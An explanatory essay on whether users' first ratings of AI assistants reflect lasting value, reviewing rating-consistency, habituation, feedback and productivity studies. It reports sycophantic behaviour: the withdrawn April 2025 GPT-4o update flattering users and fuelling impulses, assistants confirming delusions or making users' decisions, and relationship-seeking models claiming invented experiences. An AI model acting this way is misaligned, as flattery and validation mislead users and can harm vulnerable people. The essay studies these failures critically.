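People are not perfectly consistent, so some scores would change even if nobody acted on the answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

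Participants preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. The procedure did not require them to use either answer between the two ratings, so much of the change in BITE's scores could be ordinary inconsistency.

Inconsistency can even produce changes that go mostly one way. A clarity score of 5 out of 5 can only stay the same or fall, and the lowest harmfulness score can only stay the same or rise. If most first scores were near these ends of the scale, random changes would make answers look less clear and more harmful, which is the pattern BITE reported.

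Researchers could add a comparison group by choosing some answers at random and asking about them again after two days, whether or not a related email had arrived. If scores fell just as much for these answers, using the answers would not explain the drop. Researchers could also ask people which of two earlier answers had served them better. BITE's counts show how often scores rose and fell, but not whether the ranking of any two answers reversed.

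### A new conversation in every session

Larger studies follow people for days or weeks, but they usually have them rate a new conversation each time, so every score is still a first rating. If Alice gives Monday's travel plan a 5 and Friday's restaurant list a 4, the novelty may have worn off, she may have noticed the assistant's weaknesses, or the list may have been worse. The drop doesn't show that she changed her mind about the plan. These studies can test whether people's early ratings of an assistant predict their ratings once they are used to it, but not whether a particular answer turned out to be useful.

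Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 1,996 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model more or less relationship-seeking by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal calculations and varying the pattern's strength. A relationship-seeking model joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while a relationship-avoiding one was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the model and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics. After every conversation, people rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was.

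In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking AI's score then fell by 0.17 points a session while the other's rose by 0.19, and by the twentieth session the lead was 4 points. Psychologists call this fading response to repetition *habituation*. General boredom with the study can't explain the narrowing gap, because one score rose as the other fell. Dropouts are also an unlikely explanation, since 91% of participants stayed to the end and people dropped out of the versions at similar rates.

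Helpfulness ratings did not follow this pattern. The two kinds of AI differed by only 0.22 points on average, well within the margin of error, and that difference remained stable all month. Personal conversations were at first more engaging than political ones but lost that advantage, and their helpfulness ratings fell by 0.28 points a session.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their data support this for engagingness. But the relationship-seeking AI still scored higher on engagingness after four weeks, so a developer who cared only about that score would have made the same choice on the first day and the last. The shrinking lead matters more if the behaviour also has a drawback. Suppose it made answers longer, and users considered the lost time as bad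 as a 6-point drop in engagingness. The AI's lead would outweigh that drawback in the first session but not in the twentieth.

People may also want an AI more while liking it less. Participants' sadness when each week's conversations ended rose by 1.92 points a week, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access to the AI. For 23% of participants, this sadness grew over the month while their liking for the AI declined. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a partly similar pattern in behaviour from a field experiment. Giving an assistant a relational persona increased the total time people spent in sessions by 9.3% in the first six days, 6.4% in the next six and 2.6% in the last six, but its effect on the number of sessions was larger in the later periods. A company that counted only return visits would miss the shrinking effect on time.

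Some pleasing qualities last. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, and the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. Other ratings, such as how certain people felt, stayed level or fell slightly. But in the study by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less and less understood by every version of the AI, and the decline was faster with relationship-seeking AI. The two teams varied different behaviours, and users may tire of an AI's jokes and invented experiences sooner than of its agreement.

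Ratings can also rise as people get used to an assistant. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier sessions, and a third had their answers to a long questionnaire. Participants rated all three versions as more competent and useful over time, and both scores rose by 0.14 points a session. Their ratings of how appropriate the responses were did not change.

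People may have rated the AI as more competent because they had learned to ask it better questions or because some of its advice had worked. But the topic changed every day and the researchers did not test the advice, so the higher scores could reflect familiarity instead. The analysis left out the roughly one-tenth of participants who started but did not finish, and some of them may have liked the AI least.

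Akbulut and colleagues also asked whether people regretted sharing information or regretted decisions they made during the study. Regret did not differ reliably between the versions. That comparison is about personalization and does not show whether people overrated the advice when they first read it. Five days is also a short time for someone to come to regret a decision about a relationship.

*Bloom* (2025) comes closer to asking twice about the same thing, because each participant rated the same exercise app at the beginning and end of a four-week study. Usability scores fell by 11.6 points out of 100 among people whose app included an AI coach and by 4.7 points in the control group. The drop in the control group suggests that the AI coach did not cause the whole decline in the other group. The researchers suggest that the novelty had worn off, that people ran into problems as they kept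 using the app, or both. The group with the AI coach still rated the quality of the advice higher than the control group did at both times.

### The same assistant and a stricter judge

Later ratings can also fall because people have come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes cast on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only votes on pairs of models that had stayed the same throughout. Visitors could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad.

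For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Visitors found the same models less acceptable over time, but when they did pick a winner, the stronger model won just as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the beginning.

Visitors wrote their own questions and saw new answers each time, so these votes are not second ratings of the same answers. The rise also appeared in repeated votes from the same internet address, at 1.90 points a month, so stricter newcomers do not fully explain it. It persisted when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty and language of the questions and for changes to the website. They think people's standards rose as AI in general got better.

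At that pace, changing standards would raise the share of "both are bad" votes by only about a tenth of a percentage point in 44 hours, too little to explain BITE's results. Over a year, they would raise it by around 20 points, enough to make an unchanged assistant look as if it had become much worse.

Researchers can correct for this by having people rate some unchanged models in every period. If approval of an assistant falls by five points while approval of the unchanged models falls by four, only one point of the fall is specific to the assistant. When Chen and colleagues adjusted each model's results using votes on other models, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes shrank from 1.40 points to 0.19.

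### Judging a habit instead of an answer

People can be satisfied with each answer they get from an assistant and still wish they had asked it less often. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 52 people upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories, about 141,000 messages altogether. A language model picked out the personal questions and sorted them into two groups. In one, people wanted the AI to tell them what to think or do, for instance by asking whether a manager's criticism was unfair. In the other, they wanted help working it out themselves, for instance by asking what might make such criticism fair or unfair. The participants then saw charts of their own use, with examples from their messages.

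Afterwards, 23 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less than they would like. Thirty-five said the charts surprised them. One participant "felt a little gross" on learning how often they had asked the AI what to do. Nineteen planned to ask it for direction less often, while seven wanted to use AI more.

The charts may have created some of this dissatisfaction. The researchers avoided mentioning possible harms, but they labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and the second sounds more admirable. No comparison group answered the same questions without seeing charts, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone later changed their habits.

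The participants also did not score any of the old answers again, so their discomfort is not evidence that they had overrated those answers. Someone could ask an assistant for help with 300 decisions, rate its answers 4 out of 5 on average, stand by every score a month later, and still wish she had made 200 of the decisions herself. Researchers would learn this only by asking about her use of the assistant as a whole.

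## Ratings collected from deployed assistants

Study participants rate answers because a researcher asks them to, but most ratings in everyday use come from people who choose to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A company can collect hundreds of thousands of these ratings about real problems, but it seldom learns what its users did with the answers.

People also use the thumbs buttons for some complaints more than others. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports tests in which people decided how to respond to various scenarios. They readily chose the thumbs for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When they thought a problem was more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they assumed that the thumbs only recorded a vote. Thumbs data may therefore miss some of the worst answers.

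A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can reflect a first impression or a later judgment, because users can return to an old conversation and rate it after following the advice. On Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's assistant Claude, clicking a thumb also shares the conversation's text with Anthropic, and researchers can sometimes tell from the text whether the user had already acted on the advice.

### Conversations that could lead people astray

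Anthropic's researchers have used these conversations to study whether people approve of answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values.

They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the land is only scrub, even though endangered species live there. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first, even though she cares more about the forest. Or she might understand the facts and know what she values, but submit a comment the assistant wrote because she is short of time, and the comment might misstate her position.

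Researchers can rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure *disempowerment potential*, which is how much a conversation could lead to one of these effects. A doctor's appointment has this potential too, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and shapes the patient's understanding of her illness, but whether the appointment harms her depends on what the doctor does. The table shows the three forms of potential, with approximate frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study.

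| Form | Moderate | Severe | Frequency, moderate | Frequency, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant supports a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user leaves moral judgment to it | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

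The frequencies come from about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations between 12 and 19 December 2025. One language model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This standard is loose, since "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the frequencies as precise.

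Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. It was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. Users typically asked the assistant to take their side or tell them what to do, and it did.

### What the thumbs showed

The December conversations had no ratings, so Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each category with the share in the whole sample.

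For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline. This was true across topics, so the difference between personal conversations and programming does not fully explain it.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Some users said they had sent a message the assistant wrote for them and regretted it. One theme in these conversations was "It wasn't me." Approval was substantially below the baseline where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not their own, but above it where they showed signs of having adopted a false belief.

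People who adopted false beliefs resemble the players in the word game, who credited longer advice with an improvement it had not caused. A person who comes to believe from an assistant's answer that her colleagues are conspiring against her may confront them, take their denials as further proof, and still rate the answer highly. In the December sample, signs of adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%, so among the mistakes the researchers could detect, those that people failed to recognize were more common.

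Anthropic describes the fall in approval as a reversal of the earlier pattern, and refers to a gap between how users see these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. The thumbs data cannot establish that gap directly, because the people who expressed regret were not the people who gave the high ratings, and nobody rated the same conversation before and after acting.

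The classification also selected some conversations partly by how pleased the user was. A user often had to express regret to count as having acted against her values, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" will probably not click thumbs up. A remark such as "you've opened my eyes" was one sign of a false belief, but it is also praise.

These ratings also don't show how common regret is. Suppose 1,000 people send a message drafted by an assistant and 300 regret it, but only ten of them return to the conversation to say so. If eight of the ten click thumbs down and two click thumbs up, approval among people who voiced regret is 20%. It would also be 20% if only 30 people had regretted the message and the same ten had returned. The others who regretted it may have given a thumbs up when they first read the draft, or no rating at all.

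The higher approval before any sign of action has a different weakness: no user rated an alternative answer. Perhaps people who ask "Am I wrong?" give a thumbs up 85% of the time whatever the assistant replies, while other users do so 70% of the time. Conversations in which the assistant takes a side would then have above-average approval even if taking a side had no effect on ratings. The controlled experiments on sycophancy rule out this explanation for their own participants because they assigned replies at random. The thumbs data show the same association among people with real problems. But each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been rating a good summary of her tenancy agreement rather than the assistant's opinion of her landlord.

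The mix of ratings can also change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, though it stayed below 10%. One explanation Sharma and colleagues consider is that better models made fewer basic mistakes for people to complain about. Suppose a company receives 900 ratings about technical work and 100 about personal problems. If the model gets better at coding and the technical ratings fall by half, personal conversations go from 10% of the ratings to about 18%, although nothing about them has changed. A company that trains its model on these ratings would then give more weight to personal conversations, where approval is hardest to interpret.

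### What a preference model selects

Developers do not usually train an assistant on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

They first had a language model write 3,600 conversations that ended with a user asking, for example, to have a claim confirmed or to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which ones supported disempowerment. A reply would count if, for example, it simply delivered the moral verdict a user had asked for instead of turning the question back to the user's own values.

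The researchers used *best-of-N sampling*, in which the preference model scores N replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. The larger N is, the more the preference model's scores determine which reply is kept. For comparison, they added one artificial selector that always avoided disempowering replies when possible and another that always chose them.

Suppose 30% of replies are disempowering and the selector picks from four. A selector that avoids disempowering replies picks one only when all four are disempowering, which happens 0.8% of the time. A selector that favors them picks one whenever at least one of the four is disempowering, which happens 76% of the time. If the preference model favors neither kind, the rate stays at 30%.

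The real preference model behaved much like that last case. Selecting harder by its scores did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. This is somewhat reassuring, because the thumbs data suggest that users favor such replies and the model's scores did not. But the scores did not penalize them either, so this kind of selection would not fix an assistant that already gave too many of them.

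The researchers chose artificial prompts meant to provoke bad replies, so the result may not hold for ordinary requests. The judging model was also inconsistent, sometimes classifying two replies with identical advice differently because one added "but you know best". Random errors of this kind could hide a weak preference in either direction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had more direct experience of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

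The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a training signal from users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that these ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

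Changes that are harmless separately can do this together. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 7 on both the main signal and the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on thumbs. If thumbs have 20% of the weight, the flattering reply gets 6.6 overall and the honest one still wins with 7. If a second change raises the weight on pleasing users to 40%, the flattering reply gets 7.2 and training starts to favour it.

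Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests it used to decide whether a model was ready measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model.

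The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

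Kelsey Piper, a Vox writer quoted in Fortune, guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but become unbearable when every answer is flattering. She compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests but that many customers rejected. Her explanation fits the evidence that an engaging manner loses some of its appeal with repetition. However, OpenAI's trial also covered ordinary use of the model, so its users had more than a brief exposure to it.

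The complaints could also have come from a minority. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if 1% of them disliked the new version, that was five million people, even if average approval rose. OpenAI did not report whether thumbs ratings fell after the release, or how much of the sycophancy remained when it left the thumbs signal out. The episode is good evidence that favourable first ratings can lead a company to release a model it soon regrets, but weaker evidence about how individual users' opinions of particular answers changed.

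A New York Times investigation gave a less favourable account of the company's motives. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the newspaper found that OpenAI had optimized ChatGPT to increase how much people used it. It also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases show that the stakes can be very high, but not how much any one training signal contributed.

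### Measuring lasting usefulness

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if trials with users looked good. Blocking releases on these grounds would let testers overrule first ratings.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It gave no formula or results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training changed.

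OpenAI also said that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits reflect more experience than a first rating does. A cook whose soup failed three times may stop asking for recipes. But people also return out of habit or attachment, and Kirk and colleagues found that some participants grew sadder about losing an AI while liking it less. Conversely, someone who asks how to fix a dripping tap and succeeds has no reason to ask again.

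For some tasks, a company can check the result without relying on ratings or return visits. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. It counted a session as a success when the person achieved their goal and there was verifiable evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic used this measure for research and did not present it as a new way of training Claude. The measure is closer to experienced value than a thumbs up is, but tests can miss a security flaw, and there is no comparable check for advice about a marriage.

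### The same words at a different speed

Ratings from deployed assistants also depend on factors unrelated to an answer's content. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied how answers appear on the screen. Chatbots normally *stream* an answer, showing the text as the model writes it. A company can save money by storing answers to common questions and reusing them, and the whole text of a stored answer can then appear almost at once.

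The French government website compar:IA lets visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening question, the site sometimes chose at random between generating a new answer and showing the stored one. Its programmers meant stored answers to appear gradually, as new ones did, but a bug shortened the pauses. Stored answers typically took 0.3 seconds to arrive, compared with 4.3 seconds for new ones.

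Among votes that picked a winner, showing an answer all at once instead of streaming it lowered its chance of winning by 26 percentage points, although the site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable. Chen and colleagues also found 265 stored texts that had received such votes in both forms. The same texts won 57% of the time when streamed and 29% when shown all at once.

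Visitors could explain their votes with labels. When a text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The words were the same, so the text was just as complete and accurate. If anything, the fast version was slightly more useful because it saved a few seconds. This is more clearly an error than a preference for length, since extra text may contain something useful.

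Visitors may have assumed that less work had gone into an answer that appeared at once, or they may have found text easier to follow as it unfolded. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The random draw affected only about a thousand votes that picked a winner. Many of the repeated questions were also short, such as a request for the capital of France, but the penalty was no smaller for long answers than for short ones.

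An effect this large could distort a leaderboard. Suppose two models are equally good, but the site shows 30% of one model's answers from storage and always streams the other's. The first model would win about 42% of the votes instead of 50%. A site could prevent this by showing all answers at the same pace, or adjust for delivery as leaderboards already adjust for length.

Longer waits did not improve ratings in the same way. Slow answers often come from stronger models or contain more text, so Chen and colleagues compared answers of similar length from the same model, and used delays caused by busy days at the model's provider, which were unrelated to the question. They found no reliable effect of waiting on votes among streamed answers. Doubling the wait could have changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. This casts doubt on Scale AI's suggestion that users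 take a slow reply as a sign of deeper thinking.

Longer waits did make people less likely to continue a conversation. On compar:IA, 23% of visitors asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The researchers found a similar effect in nearly 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where the typical reply took only six seconds.

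Comparing two answers doesn't reveal the delay when both are slow, because neither gains an advantage. Counting follow-up questions can reveal it, but the count is hard to interpret as a measure of value, because a user who leaves after one reply may have lost patience or found what she needed, and the logs look the same in both cases.

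## Trials that measure what happened after people used the answers

Researchers can learn more than they could from website logs by following people after they use an assistant and recording an outcome, such as how long a job took or how lonely they feel a month later. If researchers also ask people what they thought of the help, they can compare those opinions with the outcomes.

In a *randomized trial*, researchers randomly assign people to use the assistant or to join a *control group* that does something else. Most of the trials below therefore test whether people correctly judge the value of using an assistant at all. None of them compares how well two answers to the same request served the same person, so they can't show how often the answer that seemed better at first turned out to be worse.

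### How fast programmers thought they were

In early 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested 16 programmers on software projects they had worked on for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use AI for each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The AI they used was mostly Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude models of the time.

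Before the tasks, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. After the study, they estimated the reduction at 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The table applies these percentages to a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
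| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

Outside experts were even more optimistic. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine learning experts 38%.

The programmers predicted reasonably well how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. They misjudged the difference AI made, which they could not observe because they did each task only once. A programmer who fixes a bug in 143 minutes with AI doesn't find out that it would have taken her 120 minutes alone, so using the tool gives her little reason to revise her forecast of its effect.

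The programmers were more critical of the AI's individual suggestions. They accepted fewer than 44%, and most reported making major changes to clean up the AI's code. An invented example shows how people can reject most suggestions and still think they are saving time. Each suggestion takes three minutes to request and check, and a good one saves six minutes of typing. If 44% are good, the average suggestion saves 2.6 minutes of typing, less than the three minutes it takes. Over 50 suggestions the programmer loses 18 minutes, but she may mainly remember the 22 times the AI saved her typing.

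The true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The programmers recorded their own times, but the researchers could check these against the programmers' screen recordings. A tool's value also depends on more than time. Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person may reasonably prefer easier work even if it takes longer. But the researchers had asked about time, and the programmers' estimates of it were wrong.

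Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. The projects were large and old, averaging over a million lines of code, and the programmers already knew them well. A beginner, or someone starting a new project, might have saved a lot of time with the same tools.

### METR's later results

Today's models are far more capable, so the 19% slowdown is now mainly useful for showing how wrong people's estimates can be. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new programmers 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both margins include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

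METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

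Researchers can miss a real benefit when participants hold back tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves her two hours out of ten. If her high opinion of AI leads her to submit only the six, the researchers will find that AI saves her no time, even though her opinion is correct.

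METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about their gains from AI, without measuring any results. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to her project.

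METR has some reasons to think that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. The researchers also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. They could view public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot experiment from November 2026, avoids the problem of held-back tasks by giving every participant the same one. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

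This trial compares two models, so it does not show how either compares with working alone. But a developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs this kind of comparison. If participants in such a trial also rated their model during the first hour, researchers could check whether the higher-rated model helped people achieve more.

### Learning with an assistant

Students who use AI to study seem to have judged its effect more accurately. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students then took a test, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, all without help.

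About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, and 88% of those users said it had helped with the task. On the first test, the students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, the difference was 3.9 points. Both differences include students who had access but did not use it. If access made no difference to those students' scores, the students who did use AI gained about 10 points on the first test.

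At the end of the trial, Contractor and Reyes asked students who had been allowed to use AI how much it had changed their test scores, and asked the control group how much it would have changed theirs. The AI group's average estimate was close to the measured effect, while the control group overestimated it.

The programmers' estimates hardly improved with use. Perhaps the students estimated better because they took a test soon after studying. A student who had copied explanations without understanding them would have struggled with the questions and noticed. The programmers had no similar way to find out how much time they had saved. However, the trial did not test this explanation, and an average can be accurate even if many of the individual estimates are too high or too low.

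A first impression of an essay can differ from what its writer learned. Graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group's, but AI had written some of the text. On the second essays, which students wrote unaided, the AI group still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, so most of the apparent gain lasted, on average.

Students who had AI do the writing for them received higher ratings than the control group on their first essays, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students who asked AI to explain things did better than the control group on both tests. Both kinds of AI user could sincerely call the assistant helpful, though perhaps only those who asked for explanations would remember the material. This comparison is weak because students chose how to use AI, and only 9% of the users, probably about seven people, relied on it mainly to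 do the work.

Other research on learning is less encouraging. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library and then did substantially worse on a test taken without AI. They also cite work in Turkish high school maths classes by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which included a version of GPT-4 that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions. Contractor and Reyes point out that results from adapted assistants may not apply to the ordinary chatbots most students use.

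Their own trial also gave everyone the same amount of time. At home, a student with an AI-written essay might stop after ten minutes and learn less than she would have by working for an hour. She might still find the assistant very helpful because it saved her time.

### Personal advice and well-being

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that studied what people did with such advice. Each of 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

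Immediately afterwards, participants rated the advice and said whether they intended to follow it. About 95% returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The chatbot had given the control group advice too, because it tended to make suggestions whatever the subject.

On their return, participants also answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The average answer was about the same whether people had talked about a personal problem or a hobby. A broad measure of well-being, covering mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life, did not differ between the groups either. So neither people's later opinion of the advice nor their measured well-being showed that talking about a problem had helped them more than talking about a hobby.

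Luettgau and colleagues write that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but this is relative to the control group. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, whose well-being had briefly risen after 20 minutes spent on something they enjoy. The difference had disappeared by the second session. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether AI advice is better or worse than none.

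The well-being measure may also be too broad to detect some benefits. It combines 90 questions, and people's scores at different times correlated at 0.89 or higher, so those who started with high well-being mostly still had it at the end. If a man books a dental appointment because the chatbot suggested it, he benefits, but his answers about sleep and social life will probably stay the same. The result is therefore good evidence against a large general benefit but weaker evidence against a small, specific one.

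Of the first ratings the trial tested, people's intention to follow the advice best predicted whether they did. In the statistical model, each extra point on the intention scale nearly doubled the odds of following the advice, which would raise a 75% chance to about 85%. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Their ratings of how valuable the advice was for them, how specific it was and how safe it was made no detectable difference.

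Rated value may still have been related to what people did, because the model included all the ratings together. If people mainly intend to follow advice they consider valuable, their intention rating already contains most of the information in their value rating, so value has little separate association with behavior in the model. The safer conclusion is that once a developer knows whether someone intends to follow the advice, that person's value rating adds little information about what they will do.

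Acting on advice is also different from benefiting from it. People who followed the advice rated its effect on their feelings about one point higher on a 5-point scale than those who didn't, and their well-being improved more. But among people who had talked about hobbies, those who followed the suggestions also did better than those who didn't. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

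Luettgau and colleagues related the first ratings to whether people followed the advice, but not to how much better it later made them feel. The trial therefore does not show whether the people who liked their advice most at first were also the most satisfied with it weeks later.

The chatbot's messages were about equally long in conversations with people who followed the advice and people who didn't. People were more likely to act on the advice when the chatbot made more suggestions per message or flattered them more, although the researchers looked at flattery separately only after seeing the main results. The trial didn't randomize flattery or the number of suggestions, so these links may reflect differences between the people in the conversations. If flattery does lead people to act, it could increase the harm from bad advice, since more than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice.

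### A breakup chatbot that people liked and that helped

In another trial, people rated a 20-minute conversation highly and also did better afterwards. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) studied 254 adults in the United States and Britain who had been through a breakup, on average about a year and a half earlier. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to a single session with a chatbot called overit, while the other 133 only answered questionnaires.

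The chatbot first asks about the breakup and looks for beliefs such as "I'll never find love again". It then questions the evidence for one of these beliefs, suggests other ways to see what happened and helps the person describe what has changed.

Right after the session, participants rated how likely they were to recommend the app. The chatbot group averaged 7.92 out of 10 and the control group 5.80. Both groups completed a 16-question breakup distress scale after a week and again after about a month. The table shows how far distress fell from its starting level among the people who answered each time.

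| | Chatbot | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 9.23 points | 3.68 points | 5.55 points |
| After about a month | 9.84 points | 7.26 points | 2.58 points |

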